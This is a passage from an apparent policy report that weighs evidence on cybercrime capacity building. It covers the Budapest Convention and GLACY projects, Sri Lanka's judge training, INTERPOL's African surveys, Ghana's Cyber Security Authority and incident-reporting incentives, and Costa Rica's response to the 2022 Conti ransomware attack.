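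A state that wants to join the Budapest Convention must first show a law, or at least a draft, that implements it. Once the existing parties agree to invite the state, it completes its own procedure for ratifying treaties. Entry therefore requires the first step of the ladder, adopting a document, but not evidence that anyone has used the law.

Membership in the convention can also make up for some missing capacity. One government told the Council of Europe that, as a small and poor country, it could never negotiate a separate agreement with every state whose evidence it might need. Once it joined, dozens of countries had a duty to help it.

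### The Bucharest office and its projects

Since April 2014 the Council of Europe has run its assistance from an office in Bucharest, in space the Romanian government lends for free. Its experts comment on draft laws, train police, prosecutors and judges, and advise on contact points and forensic laboratories. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that the office had 47 staff at the end of 2025 and supported 294 activities that year, bringing the total since it opened to about 2,700. Its seven projects had a combined budget of €40.8 million over several years, mostly from the European Union.

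The GLACY (Global Action on Cybercrime) projects have the widest reach. The second, GLACY+, ran from March 2016 to February 2024 with a budget of €18.9 million. Its successor, GLACY-e, has €13.25 million and will run until the end of 2028. INTERPOL runs the police training. Eight hub countries, including Ghana, Chile and Sri Lanka, share what they have learned with others in their regions.

The Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime* lists the results of projects from March 2016 to December 2024. The projects reached 129 countries and supported legislation in 44. Laws were largely in place in 29 countries, and 25 Global South countries became parties to the Convention.

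These are all outputs, and they overlap. A country needs a law or a draft before it can join, so counting both new laws and new parties partly counts the same achievement twice. "Reached" may mean only that one official attended a workshop. In 2025, about 50 countries were eligible for a broad range of help, while some 90 others took part in at least some activities. The office also reserves most of its help beyond legislation for states that have joined or been invited to, which gives governments a reason to join even if they do not plan to enforce the law. The Council of Europe itself attributes some of the growing interest since 2022 to a new protocol on electronic evidence and to the UN's adoption of its own cybercrime treaty.

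Most states that have signed the protocol have not ratified it. By December 2025, 52 had signed, but only four had ratified it by April 2026, one short of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

### Counting laws

The office also tracks legislation worldwide, including laws it did not help write. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026) counts a state's offences as "largely in place" if its law matches most of the Convention's articles on offences. It counts the powers to secure evidence separately.

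| States with laws largely in place | January 2013 | January 2018 | February 2020 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences, all 193 states | 70 | 93 | 106 | 134 |
| Offences, 54 African states | 6 | 14 | 22 | 34 |
| Evidence powers, all 193 states | 50 | 74 | 82 | 104 |
| Evidence powers, 54 African states | 5 | 10 | 16 | 27 |

The Council of Europe says the pace of reform has increased significantly since 2018, but its figures show only a modest increase worldwide. In the five years before 2018, 23 states reached the standard on offences, and 41 did so in the almost eight years after, a rise from 4.6 to about 5.2 a year. The increase was larger in Africa, from 1.6 to about 2.5 a year. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the projects, because GLACY had already begun by 2014.

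Some of the counts also depend on judgement. The number of Asian states with evidence powers fell from 13 to 11 between 2018 and 2020, and the number in Europe fell from 39 to 37 between 2020 and 2025. Some governments may have repealed their laws, but it seems more likely that the office reclassified them. The office acknowledges that evidence powers are sometimes hard to identify without a more detailed assessment.

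Cybercrime offences are in the laws of 134 states, but only 104 have specific powers to collect electronic evidence, so at least 30 have the offences without the powers. Prosecutors in those states can charge a hacker but have to collect the evidence under general rules on search and seizure. In many countries, governments leave draft laws waiting for years or abandon them, and some pass a law without the regulations that put it into effect. Others hold a law back until they have the capacity to apply it. This is a sensible way to avoid giving institutions work they can't yet do, but a count of laws makes these governments look worse than those that pass a law and then ignore it.

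### Investigations, convictions and requests for evidence

There is good evidence that some states use these laws. In 2019 Georgia helped break up a network that had used malware called GozNym to try to steal an estimated $100 million from more than 41,000 victims. A Georgian court sentenced the leader to seven years in prison and an associate to five, largely on evidence from partner countries. Georgia has few legal assistance agreements outside Europe and relies on the Convention instead. In Romania, a gang took €800,000 from more than 20 cash machines in under 90 minutes in 2016. Police caught one man with €17,000 of it, and he received four years for computer fraud and membership of an organised crime group. The break-in to the bank's systems remained unsolved.

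Governments chose these cases for a report meant to show other states the benefits of the Convention, so they do not show how often investigations succeed. Costa Rica supplied a closer measure, reporting that 94 of the 6,342 online fraud cases it recorded between 2014 and 2019 led to prosecution, or about 1.5 percent. Most of that period came before the country joined the Convention in January 2018 and later set up a specialised prosecution unit. But low rates are normal even among members. In 2026 the Council of Europe wrote that only a very small share of the cybercrime that victims report leads to a court decision.

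Requests between the contact points give a better measure of routine use. These are the figures that governments reported to the Council of Europe for its 2020 collection:

| State | Period | Requests sent | Requests received |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | January to September 2019 | 169 | 77 |
| France | 2019 | 138 | 130 |
| Italy | 2018 | 69 | 39 |
| Belgium | 2019 | 27 | 10 |
| Chile | mid-October 2019 to late January 2020 | 19 | not reported |
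| Dominican Republic | 2016 to 2019 | 37 | not reported |

The Dominican Republic, a hub country, sent fewer than one request a month, while Chile, another hub, sent about six and Britain about 19. Part of the difference comes from population and the amount of online crime. The figures are also incomplete because many countries keep poor statistics or none. The British and Dominican totals include requests sent through other networks. Requests can also fail. Of the 43 preservation requests Turkey received in four years, 21 led to preservation, five were still in progress, and Turkey refused 17 because the data was gone or for technical reasons.

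The best independent evidence concerns the treaty rather than the training. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), Kai-Lung Hui, Seung Hyun Kim and Qiu-Hong Wang studied denial-of-service attacks on 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008. These attacks flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding. Twenty-three of the countries had signed the Convention, 12 of them with reservations, which exempt a state from particular clauses. Enforcing the Convention reduced attacks by 11.8 percent on average, and by up to 68.7 percent where a state applied it in full. States with reservations saw no decline. The refusal to preserve stored data for other countries was a particularly important reservation.

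Attacks on countries that did not enforce the Convention increased, which suggests that attackers switched to victims whose police had less foreign help. A state with poor enforcement may shelter criminals who attack its neighbours, but it also draws attacks away from them. Rich states therefore have less selfish reason to help such states than they would if everyone's security were only as good as that of the weakest state.

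The data are almost two decades old and cover one kind of crime. They are also weak evidence about low-capacity states, because even in 2013, 43 of the 57 states that had joined the convention, signed it or been invited to join were European.

No independent evaluation of GLACY's effect on investigations or convictions seems to be public. The Council of Europe (2025) reports that numerous audits and evaluations, including an internal audit of the Bucharest office in 2024, confirmed its risk management, internal controls and compliance with donors' contracts. Such audits can show that the office spent the money properly, but not whether prosecutors won more cases.

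### Sri Lanka's judges

Sri Lanka passed its Computer Crimes Act in 2007 and based it largely on the Convention. It joined GLACY in 2014 and a year later became the first South Asian party to the Convention. The projects then concentrated on teaching Sri Lankans to train one another.

The approach follows a rule in the Council of Europe's *Principles of judicial training on cybercrime and electronic evidence*, under which judges and prosecutors should receive most of their training from trained colleagues. In spring 2016 the project held a four-day course in Colombo to turn a group of judges into trainers, then a two-day course for prosecutors. Judges from Tonga were among those who took an advanced course in August and September, and later in September the project supported the first national delivery of the introductory course. High Court judges and newly appointed judges attended workshops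 in 2017, and three more workshops for district judges and magistrates ended in March 2018.

By then more than 300 judges had taken part, about 200 of them district judges and magistrates, according to ICTA (2018), the government's technology agency. They studied the law on computer offences, the handling of electronic evidence and international cooperation. Sri Lankan judges also taught a course in Nepal. Police officers trained by GLACY taught its courses in every region, reaching over 600 colleagues, according to ICTA's *Preparing for GLACY+ in Sri Lanka*.

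This achieves more than a seminar by a foreign expert, because the skill stays in the country and new judges can learn from older ones. But it hasn't yet had to continue without support. Sri Lanka is still a hub country, and the project was still supporting the course for new judges in 2019.

Under the Computer Crimes Act, police need a magistrate's warrant to search a computer or intercept a communication, so a magistrate who understands the technology can both help an investigation and limit it. The programme's published results don't include how many warrant applications were granted or refused before and after the training, which would show whether the courses changed magistrates' decisions.

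Sri Lanka's requests to other countries provide better evidence of change. By 2020 it had sent 37 requests and received 30 replies, some of which helped police trace the phone numbers behind fake Facebook accounts. After bombers killed more than 250 people at Easter 2019, investigators obtained account details and messages from foreign service providers. They also gathered evidence through joint investigations, which relied on legal changes that Sri Lanka had made since joining the Convention. Other governments would probably have helped after an attack on that scale anyway, but officials used a new law to do something new, which puts this part of the programme on the third step of the ladder.

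More recent evidence is less favourable. The Morning Telegraph, a Sri Lankan news site, reported a government minister's figures on complaints to the police, apparently about online abuse and crime. Police had resolved 982 of the 3,159 complaints they received in 2024 (31 percent) and 572 of the 4,742 they had received in 2025 by the time the minister spoke (12 percent). They had had less time to resolve the newer complaints, so the percentages exaggerate any decline, but complaints were clearly growing faster than the police could deal with them.

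Sri Lankan police are also raiding scam centres, where large groups defraud people online. Xinhua's *Sri Lanka arrests 1,093 foreigners in cybercrime crackdown in 2026* (2026) reported 27 operations by mid-August and moves to deport or repatriate those arrested. In October, Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Yet to Prosecute a Single Suspect as Online Scam Operations* (2026) reported no prosecutions over such operations. That claim comes from one news site and covers only scam operations, so courts may well have convicted people of other computer crimes.

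If it is right, lack of capacity does not fully explain the result. A force that can raid 27 sites in under eight months has staff and information. A government could reasonably prefer deportation, which is quick and avoids a trial that may need witnesses and bank records from several countries. But the suspects are then free to start again elsewhere, and the 300 judges have no cases to try. Dilan Siriwardana, an official in Sri Lanka's Financial Intelligence Unit, gives a more positive account in the Council of Europe's *Empowering Sri Lanka in the fight against cybercrime*. He credits INTERPOL's training on digital assets with helping the authorities dismantle several criminal networks. He wrote it for the programme's own website in 2024 and names no case or conviction.

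### What African police told INTERPOL

The gap between passing cybercrime laws and using them is also visible in Africa, where legislation has grown fastest. In INTERPOL's (2025) survey of its African member countries, 75 percent said that their legal frameworks and capacity to prosecute needed improvement, and 95 percent reported inadequate training, too few resources or a lack of specialised tools. Some 86 percent wanted better cooperation with other countries and blamed slow formal procedures and poor access to data on foreign servers. Only 30 percent had a system for reporting incidents.

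By December 2025, 53 of Africa's 54 states had taken part in Council of Europe cybercrime activities. Despite this help, nearly every country still reports a shortage.

The survey does not prove that the help failed. Cybercrime has grown to more than 30 percent of reported crime in western and eastern Africa, so police may be better trained than before but further behind. The 95 percent figure also combines several problems, so it can't show which is worst, and few police forces anywhere would say they had enough money. INTERPOL also receives funds to train police under GLACY-e, which gives it an interest in finding unmet needs. African police can act when others coordinate them, as they did in Operation Serengeti and Operation Red Card, two INTERPOL campaigns that together led to more than 1,000 arrests. In Sri Lanka, however, scam cases seem not to have progressed beyond arrests.

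### Nigeria and the use of cybercrime law against critics

Cybercrime laws can also be used to suppress speech. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act of 2015 made it a crime to knowingly send false messages online to cause annoyance, insult or ill will. Police used this offence to arrest journalists and critics of officials. In 2020 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that it violated freedom of expression, and Nigeria's parliament narrowed the wording in 2024. Complaints continued, and the Nigerian newspaper *BusinessDay* reported a warning from envoys that misuse of the law put free speech at risk.

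The Convention contains no such offence, and in June 2020 Nigeria had only been invited to join, so neither the treaty nor membership of it caused these arrests. The programmes were still involved. In 2020 the Council of Europe listed Nigeria among the countries that had adopted or were adopting laws in line with the Convention, often with the Council's technical assistance. The Council counts laws by whether they include the Convention's offences, so a state that also makes it a crime to insult officials is counted the same as one that does not.

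The programmes responded mainly with advice. In September 2017 GLACY+ and ECOWAS held a conference in Abuja, Nigeria, on harmonising cybercrime laws while protecting human rights and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *all reports* page lists a discussion paper on freedom of expression in action against cybercrime and a report on the Article 15 safeguards in Eastern Europe and the Caucasus, both from 2023. In 2025 GLACY-e supported further legislative reform in Nigeria, but the office's annual report gives no detail of what changed.

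The existing parties had more influence before they invited Nigeria, when they could have insisted on a narrower law. They invited it while the offence was still in force, and Nigeria has since become a party. In their defence, excluding Nigeria would have denied its police access to foreign evidence in fraud cases and left the Council of Europe with less say over the later reform. The 2024 amendment might support this argument, but the ECOWAS judgment is at least as likely to have caused the amendment.

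Greater state capacity helps a government carry out bad policies as well as good ones. Police can use a forensic laboratory to trace a fraudster or a newspaper's source, and quicker access to subscriber records helps with both. No one knows how often officers have used skills from these programmes against critics. An AI authority could raise the same problem if it had the power to demand users' conversations from a developer after an incident, since a government might want those records for reasons unrelated to safety.

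Training judges alongside police offers some protection, provided the judges are independent and the law requires officers to get warrants from them. Donors could also ask for evidence that the safeguards work before paying for more investigative power. That evidence could start with the number of warrants magistrates refuse and the number of people charged under a cybercrime law for something they wrote.

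## National incident response teams and the reporting of cyber incidents

Police can investigate a computer crime only if they hear about it, and many victims are more concerned with restoring their systems than with an arrest. For help with recovery, they turn to a national incident response team, which usually has no power to arrest anyone. The team may be part of a ministry, a regulator or an intelligence service, or it may be a separate agency.

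### From the first report to the warning

Suppose staff at a water company find their billing files locked on a Saturday night and a ransom note on the screen. They first need to know whom to tell. Togo's national incident response team, CERT.tg, publishes a phone number, an email address and separate forms for individuals, companies, public administrations and other response teams, with a separate category for companies that run essential services.

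A national team also needs enough staff to answer incident reports at any hour. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, slightly more than four people working 40 hours each can cover. Holidays, illness and training raise the requirement to five or six people. Kosovo's national team had two people when reviewers visited in 2019.

The officer on duty then decides how serious the report is, which is called triage. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded 1,129 incidents in three months, according to its *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2026* (2026). It graded one highly significant, 11 significant and 29 moderate, together less than 4 percent of the total. Forty-nine incidents accounted for 91 percent of the money that victims reported losing. Most of the rest were routine. In the last quarter of 2025, 1,041 reports went through general triage, and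 84 percent of them affected individuals (NCSC, *Incidents and referrals*). To pick the water company's report out of hundreds of scam reports, the officer needs experience and some knowledge of the country, such as which firm supplies half the capital. The officer also needs to know which agency should take the scams.

The team's specialists may then tell the victim company which machines to disconnect, save the records that show how the attackers got in, and restore files from backups. The company's lawyers will want to know whether the team may copy customers' data and whether it will pass what it sees to the police or a regulator. Without a law that settles this, a cautious company may refuse access. Even with access, the team sometimes cannot do much. In the 2026 edition of INTERPOL's African survey, 66 percent of agencies said that ransomware victims could not recover their encrypted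 files. An INTERPOL operation decrypted 30 terabytes of data in Ghana in late 2025, but INTERPOL calls such successes exceptional.

Finally, the team warns other water companies by sending them technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, ideally without naming the victim. Many teams mark each warning with a colour that shows how widely it may be shared, from red for named people only to clear for anyone. The team needs a secure way to send the data, a list of the right contacts and the victim's permission. The warning benefits every company except the one that reported the attack, which helps explain why so many companies do not report attacks.

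### What African governments have

Few African governments have all the systems needed to record and investigate cyber incidents. In INTERPOL's 2025 survey, 30 percent of African member countries had an incident reporting system, 29 percent had a repository for digital evidence, and 19 percent had a database of cyber threats. Without such a database, an officer will struggle to notice that an attack on a bank came from the same servers as an earlier attack on a ministry.

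INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) does not repeat those measures, so it cannot show whether the shares have risen. Its survey covers 36 of 49 member countries. The response rate was 94 percent in West Africa and 85 percent in southern Africa, but 63 percent in Central Africa and 56 percent in East Africa. Overstretched units are probably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire, so the averages may overstate the continent's capacity.

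Of the 36 countries surveyed, 94 percent said they had too few tools for digital forensics, and 78 percent reported inadequate budgets, equipment and specialist staff. Only six had a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many had a unit of fewer than ten. These are police units, and a response team in another ministry may be better or worse off. But the two have to work together, and 72 percent of respondents said that agencies exchanged data slowly. INTERPOL rates cooperation between response teams as high in East Africa, moderate in West Africa, mixed in Southern Africa and underdeveloped in Central Africa. It suspects that Central Africa's low count of ransomware attacks is due to underreporting.

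About 89 percent of the 36 countries described under-reporting as a pervasive problem. The reasons they gave included a lack of formal reporting channels, victims' fear for their reputations, a lack of the forensic skill to establish what had happened, and companies' uncertainty about what the law required.

Countries' cooperation with private companies may not have declined, although the INTERPOL report states that 44 percent of countries now see "significant or some improvement" in it, down from 89 percent. The 89 percent in the 2025 survey were countries that said this work *needed* improvement. The report names only five countries that set a deadline for disclosing incidents, which is 24 hours in Ghana and 72 hours in Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa. INTERPOL took the list from a guide to data protection law, so the 72-hour rules probably concern leaks of personal data. In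 that case, a company could suffer an attack that stops its machines without having to tell anyone.

### Ghana

Ghana's duty is broader, and its record shows what a government can build in under ten years. It set up a national response team in 2014 with money from a World Bank project. The team still had few staff in 2017, according to *Ghana*, a case study for the World Bank by Collett and de Salins (2023). There was no official contact point for incidents, so few people reported any, and the government had little idea how many attacks the country suffered.

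In 2017 Ghana's president made cybersecurity a priority, and a new secretariat opened with three staff. It had 16 in 2018 and more than 100 by 2023, after the 2020 Cybersecurity Act had turned it into the Cyber Security Authority. The World Bank paid for an incident management platform, a contact centre and a forensics laboratory. Its three digital projects in Ghana since 2006 came to $498 million, of which about $20 million was for cybersecurity. Collett and de Salins worked with the authority's staff, and a World Bank trust fund paid for their study, so their praise is not independent. Still, the sequence they describe suggests that money was not the main obstacle before 2017, because the Bank was already paying for the national incident response team, which grew only after the president took an interest.

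The Parliament of Ghana's *Cybersecurity Act, 2020* (2020) requires the person in charge of an institution to report an incident within 24 hours of detecting it, either to the response team for the institution's sector or to the national team. Anyone who fails to report must pay the authority an administrative penalty. Reporting is optional for individuals. Private security firms need a licence from the authority and must also report incidents, so a bank can't expect a firm it hires after an attack to keep the attack secret. The authority must share what it learns with sector teams, licensed firms and other relevant institutions.

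The Act provides for a dedicated fund, which can draw on the national budget, grants, charges on financial firms and a share of the fees for online government services. Each sector must pay for its own response team, but the health sector's team was to start with World Bank support. By 2023 three sector teams were running, for government, finance and telecoms. According to the National Information Technology Agency, the government team works under the national team, which handles incidents that cross sectors or borders. A published summary of a proposed *Cyber Security Amendment Bill* lists 12 percent of the communications service tax and 9 percent of corporate tax among the authority's future sources of revenue. Even a fraction of this revenue would make the authority far less dependent on donors.

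Reports have risen quickly. The half-year figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from BusinessGhana's *Ghana loses GHC14.94m to cyber crime in 2025* (2025). The full-year total comes from Arkoh's *Cyber Security Authority logs surge in cyber inquiries amid rising concerns* (2026), and the latest figure comes from the Cyber Security Authority's *2026 National Cyber Security Awareness Month launched to Build Digital Trust* (2026).

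| Period | Incidents recorded | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 1,317 | 220 |
| January to June 2025 | 2,008 | 335 |
| All of 2025 | 4,604 | 384 |
| January to July 2026 | 3,876 | 554 |

The monthly average grew by about two and a half times in two years. Confirmed incidents are only part of the authority's work. According to Arkoh, 23,363 people contacted it in 2025, or 64 a day, and four in five of them needed advice and had no incident to record.

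Ghana's communications minister said that the national team recorded 3,500 incidents between January and March 2026 (Telecoms Chamber, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the authority's total of 3,876 up to July. If both figures counted the same thing, only 376 incidents would have been recorded in the following four months. The minister's figure probably includes attacks that the team's systems detected but nobody reported.

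At its second-quarter rate, New Zealand would record about 4,500 incidents a year, almost the same number as Ghana, which has more than six times as many people. The two countries may define incidents differently, and a larger share of New Zealanders is online, but most Ghanaian victims probably still tell nobody.

None of these totals separates companies from individuals, so it is harder to establish whether companies report. In the first half of 2025, online fraud, cyberbullying and blackmail made up 75 percent of the cases, and most victims of such crimes are private people, who have no duty to report. The Bank of Ghana counted 24,778 fraud cases at banks, smaller deposit-takers and payment companies in 2025, more than five times the authority's total for incidents of all kinds. Some of those cases may not have involved computers, but financial firms can evidently record and report fraud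 in large numbers.

In *Bridging the legal divide* (2024), the Ghanaian lawyer Ankomah considers the law up to date but finds weaknesses in late regulations, poor public knowledge and slow enforcement. In September 2026 Divine Selase Agbeti, the authority's director-general, warned that it would use its powers against institutions that ignored their obligations. He gave no example of a company penalised for failing to report an incident, and until there is one, compliance with the 24-hour rule will depend mainly on goodwill.

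It is also difficult to say who stayed, because headcounts don't show turnover. A team can double in size while losing the people foreign consultants trained. The institution has lasted, however. Ghana elected a new government in 2024 and the authority has since had a new director-general, but it still takes reports and joins police operations, including one near Tema that led to 39 arrests. That puts Ghana on the third step of the ladder.

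The evidence that the reforms reduced harm is weaker. In 2022, ransomware hit the electricity sector, and some customers lost power for up to a week. Collett and de Salins believe the damage would have been much worse before the reforms, because the authority could coordinate the response. They may be right, but there is no similar attack from before 2017 to compare it with.

### Small states and regional networks

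A very small country has trouble sustaining a national incident response team even if it can fund one. At New Zealand's rate of reporting, a state the size of Tonga, with about 100,000 people, would record about 85 incidents a year, of which about three would be moderate or worse. Its specialists would rarely see a serious attack and would soon be out of practice. Small states therefore have a strong reason to share experts, as the Pacific islands do to some extent.

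Much of the money comes from Australia. In Digital Watch's *Main Session* (2024), a record of a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, Australia's cyber ambassador, Brendan Dowling, said that his government helps Pacific countries during major attacks, replaces pirated software and outdated servers, drafts laws and strategies, and trains response teams. He conceded that earlier programmes had often been untargeted and inappropriate, and said that Australia now designs each one with the recipient. A panellist from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a platform on which governments, companies and other organisations coordinate cyber capacity building, said that recipient countries often felt overwhelmed by uncoordinated projects.

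GFCE's *Lessons Learned Cyber Incident Management Capacity Building* describes a senior specialist at APNIC, the non-profit registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The specialist travels between new response teams, trains them on site and visits internet providers along the way. The specialist knows most of the region's teams and favours no vendor. If a ministry's only trained technician leaves for a bank, the specialist can provide continuity by training the successor. But if APNIC cut the post, all the teams would lose their adviser at once.

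Companies may trust a visiting expert from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, sooner than a government office. APNIC usually starts with network operators and then brings in local vendors, service providers and officials, so a technician at an island's internet company may already know whom to ask for help before any law requires a report. But the island's government will not learn of an incident from an informal call to an expert abroad unless someone passes the information on.

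There is much less evidence from the Pacific than from Ghana on whether trained staff stay and whether companies report incidents. The Oceania Cyber Security Centre (OCSC) proposes to judge assistance by repeating the Oxford maturity review after a few years and comparing the results. A response team's staff list and its log of incoming reports would show more directly whether staff stay and companies report.

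Countries can share only some of the work of responding to incidents. Experts abroad can analyse malicious software, write warnings and fly in after a disaster. Togo's team already uses some foreign analysis, since its website lists studies of attacks on French organisations. A neighbouring country's team would find it harder to learn which local company runs the water supply, speak to its manager in the right language or order the company to hand over records. A small state could therefore manage with two or three people who know the country well, as long as they can call on a larger team elsewhere.

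### What practitioners have learned

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise began collecting lessons on incident management from its members in 2018. The members had run or funded training, emergency drills, maturity assessments and projects to build teams from scratch. They concluded that long relationships worked better than single workshops, and that projects should build procedures and infrastructure as well as skills. They advised starting small, for example with one technical problem or a simple response plan, before moving on to harder work. Trainees learned most when they later spent time working in another country's team.

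They also listed problems that training could not solve. Government departments sometimes compete for control of the national team. Many teams have small budgets, hire people for reasons other than merit and do not reward good work. Repairing a country's civil service can take years, and a cybersecurity project cannot do it alone. Some laws define a security incident so broadly that it covers offensive content, which makes a technical team responsible for censorship.

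These are practitioners' judgements, not measured effects. GFCE's members did not compare countries that received long projects with similar countries that received short ones, and organisations that depend on project funding have an interest in recommending longer projects. The members admitted that the number of contacts between a project and its recipients was a poor measure of success, and that better measures, such as how well a team handles reported incidents, were rarely possible without a long engagement. Ghana's history supports part of their advice, since World Bank funding continued through several projects. But the funding continued for years before the team became useful, so a long relationship was not enough without a government that wanted the result.

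### Why companies keep quiet

A simple calculation shows why a legal duty often fails. Let *B* be the value of the help a company receives when it reports, *R* the cost of reporting, *F* the fine for silence and *p* the chance that the authority discovers an incident the company hid. A company that cares only about money reports if

*B* + *pF* > *R*.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10,000 in lost customers, staff time and awkward questions. The national response team's help is worth $1,000, the fine for not reporting is $100,000, and the chance of discovery is 2 percent. The company stays silent, because the help and the expected fine it would avoid total only $3,000. Doubling the fine raises the total to $5,000, which is still too little. If the team instead gives help worth $6,000 and protects the company's name well enough to reduce the cost of reporting to $7,000, the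 total is $8,000 and the company reports, with the fine and the chance of discovery unchanged.

A low-capacity state has few inspectors, so the probability of detecting a violation, *p*, is small, and a parliament can raise the fine, *F*, on paper without changing much. Ghana's rule for licensed security firms is a cheap way to raise *p* because it requires those firms to report incidents. It works only if companies hire licensed firms, which Agbeti has been urging banks and payment companies to do. The 24-hour reporting deadline also starts only when the institution detects the incident, so a company can avoid triggering it by not checking its systems.

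Where the team sits within government affects *R*. At a 2018 workshop described by GFCE, people from governments, response teams and the technical community said that companies may distrust a team inside an intelligence agency, and may avoid one inside a regulator that can fine them for the incident they are reporting. They thought either arrangement could work with suitable safeguards. Ghana's national team belongs to an authority that licenses security firms, audits critical systems, collects penalties and must be able to intercept communications with a court warrant. According to the summary, the proposed amendment would also let the authority inspect business premises without a warrant, given reasonable cause and prior notice. Such inspections would make hidden incidents easier to find but could make companies warier of contacting the team.

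The Bank of Ghana's figures suggest that a regulator can still collect many reports. Banks may be willing to report because they need the central bank's approval to operate, already send it other information, and are not singled out in the industry totals it publishes. John Awuah, head of the Ghana Association of Banks, says its members share information on incidents with the central bank, the police, the Cyber Security Authority and one another. If this explanation is right, an authority should begin with industries that already answer to a regulator, and a government that wanted its response team to take reports about AI systems could do the same.

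Ghana's overall rise in reports probably has less to do with the legal duty, since so many of the cases concern individuals. People had nowhere to report before the reforms. The government then opened an online portal, a hotline, a text-message number and a mobile app, and advertised them each October in a cybersecurity month whose events had reached 275,000 people by 2021. People had used the channels more than 50,000 times by 2023. Crime and the number of Ghanaians online were also growing, and nobody has separated these causes. A stronger test would compare the number of reports before and after a new channel opened, ideally in a country that did not change its law at the same time. Burkina Faso opened a reporting platform for cybercrime in February 2025, and its police could easily publish such counts.

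## Costa Rica and Albania after national cyberattacks

Ghana built its cybersecurity authority without a national emergency, but Costa Rica and Albania had one first. Cyberattacks in 2022 cut off public services in both countries, and within a year the United States had promised each $25 million. Their experience helps show what large amounts of aid after a disaster can achieve, and whether governments need a disaster before they act.

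### What Costa Rica had on paper

Costa Rica looked fairly well prepared. A 2012 decree had created a national incident response team, CSIRT-CR, with authority to coordinate computer security across ministries, autonomous agencies and state banks. A national strategy for 2017 to 2021 covered eight areas, including critical infrastructure and risk management. The country joined the Budapest Convention in 2018 and began receiving help from GLACY+ that year. *Estrategia Nacional de Ciberseguridad de Costa Rica*, a draft of the next strategy from the responsible ministry, the Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT), reports that the country climbed 39 places in the UN telecoms agency's Global Cybersecurity Index between 2018 and 2020, to 76th. Maturity reviews on the Oxford model also found progress between 2016 and 2020.

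Before the attacks, only three officials handled cybersecurity for the Costa Rican state, and they worked Monday to Friday, 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., according to an interview with Gezer Molina, the ministry's director of cybersecurity (Pacheco, 2026, in *Micitt*). Nobody was on duty at night, at weekends or on holidays, which is when Molina says incidents always come. The index measures a country's commitment to cybersecurity, so Costa Rica could rise in it without round-the-clock staff.

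Foreign advisers had been involved for years. In 2021 the Organization of American States and an EU project helped the ministry review its expiring strategy, and the review recommended legal, technical and organisational changes.

### The Conti attack

In April 2022 the ransomware group Conti broke into Costa Rican government systems. It demanded $20 million, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023). Conti and a second group, Hive, attacked the Finance Ministry and the Social Security Fund, The Tico Times reported. The attacks disrupted access to medical records, tax systems and teachers' pay (Defense One, 2023).

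President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May. More than 20 public institutions were in difficulty by then, and the decree let the national emergency commission draw up and fund a plan, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rican Emergencies Commission With Green Light to Develop a Cybersecurity Crisis*.

Costa Rica's state auditor, the Comptroller General, later found that the attacks had disrupted the ordinary work of at least 45,535 officials and affected 49 types of procedure or service. Under the emergency plan, the response was to cost ₡15,949 million (roughly $25 million at 2022 exchange rates), with about 70 percent coming from the institutions' own budgets and the rest from the National Emergency Fund. The United States offered about the same amount a year later.

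### What the American money bought

American experts went to Costa Rica at once, but the large donation took much longer. A senior White House official visited at the end of March 2023 to announce it, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023). Chaves had asked for the money, which still needed approval from Congress. Costa Rica's planning ministry approved the project that August. MICITT's *Oficialización de los Lineamientos para la Implementación del Proyecto de Fortalecimiento* set the rules for distributing the donation in May 2024, two years after the emergency decree, though some equipment may have arrived earlier.

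Under those rules, an American foundation buys the goods and services, and the Costa Rican government receives no cash. The ministry decides who receives them, starting with the 18 ministries of the executive and then giving priority to institutions that run essential services, have little capacity or have suffered attacks. Each recipient has to form a cybersecurity group and name a contact person. In return it gets software licences, equipment, training and a link to a security operations centre, whose staff monitor networks for signs of intrusion.

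The Costa Rican rules describe the centre that the donation pays for as a temporary service in which specialists monitor the networks and handle incidents, although American officials spoke of helping the country establish a national centre. A country can buy round-the-clock monitoring this way far sooner than it can recruit and train its own analysts, but the monitoring ends with the contract. Under the rules, recipients were therefore instructed to budget for protection at least as good from 2026. Setting this money aside has become more important since the United States began cutting foreign assistance in 2025. The ministries' budgets for 2026 and 2027 will show which of them chose to pay for continued protection.

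Neither the Costa Rican rules nor the cybersecurity chapter of the ministry's latest annual report shows how much of the $25 million went on monitoring, licences, equipment and training respectively. The ministry should have this information, because the rules require CSIRT-CR to register every donated device, the expiry date of every licence and everyone who received training. Panama opened a government monitoring centre for about $4 million, according to Angulo's *Centro de Operaciones de Ciberseguridad refuerza monitoreo en instituciones*, so much of the Costa Rican donation presumably went on licences and services for individual ministries.

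A second American project began five months after the first. U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023) announced $9.8 million over three years to help the Ministry of Public Security set up a separate operations centre by 2026. Police networks may need their own monitoring, but two centres in a country of about five million people are likely to compete for the same specialists.

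### Costa Rica in 2026

The clearest change is in staffing. MICITT's *Memoria 2025-2026* reports that the Cybersecurity Directorate became a permanent part of the state in 2025, with 21 people, which helped the government lift the state of emergency. Its staff work around the clock, and 21 people are enough to keep three or four posts filled at all times.

| Measure | Before the 2022 attacks | Latest |
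|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 3, in office hours | 21, day and night |
| Incidents the ministry handled | no comparable figure | 15 in 2025; 35 in 2026 up to late November |
| Time to detect and contain an attack | no figure | shorter, according to the ministry, which gives no figure |
| Municipalities under monitoring | no figure | "very few" of 84 |
| Cybersecurity law | none | none; the ministry is preparing a bill |

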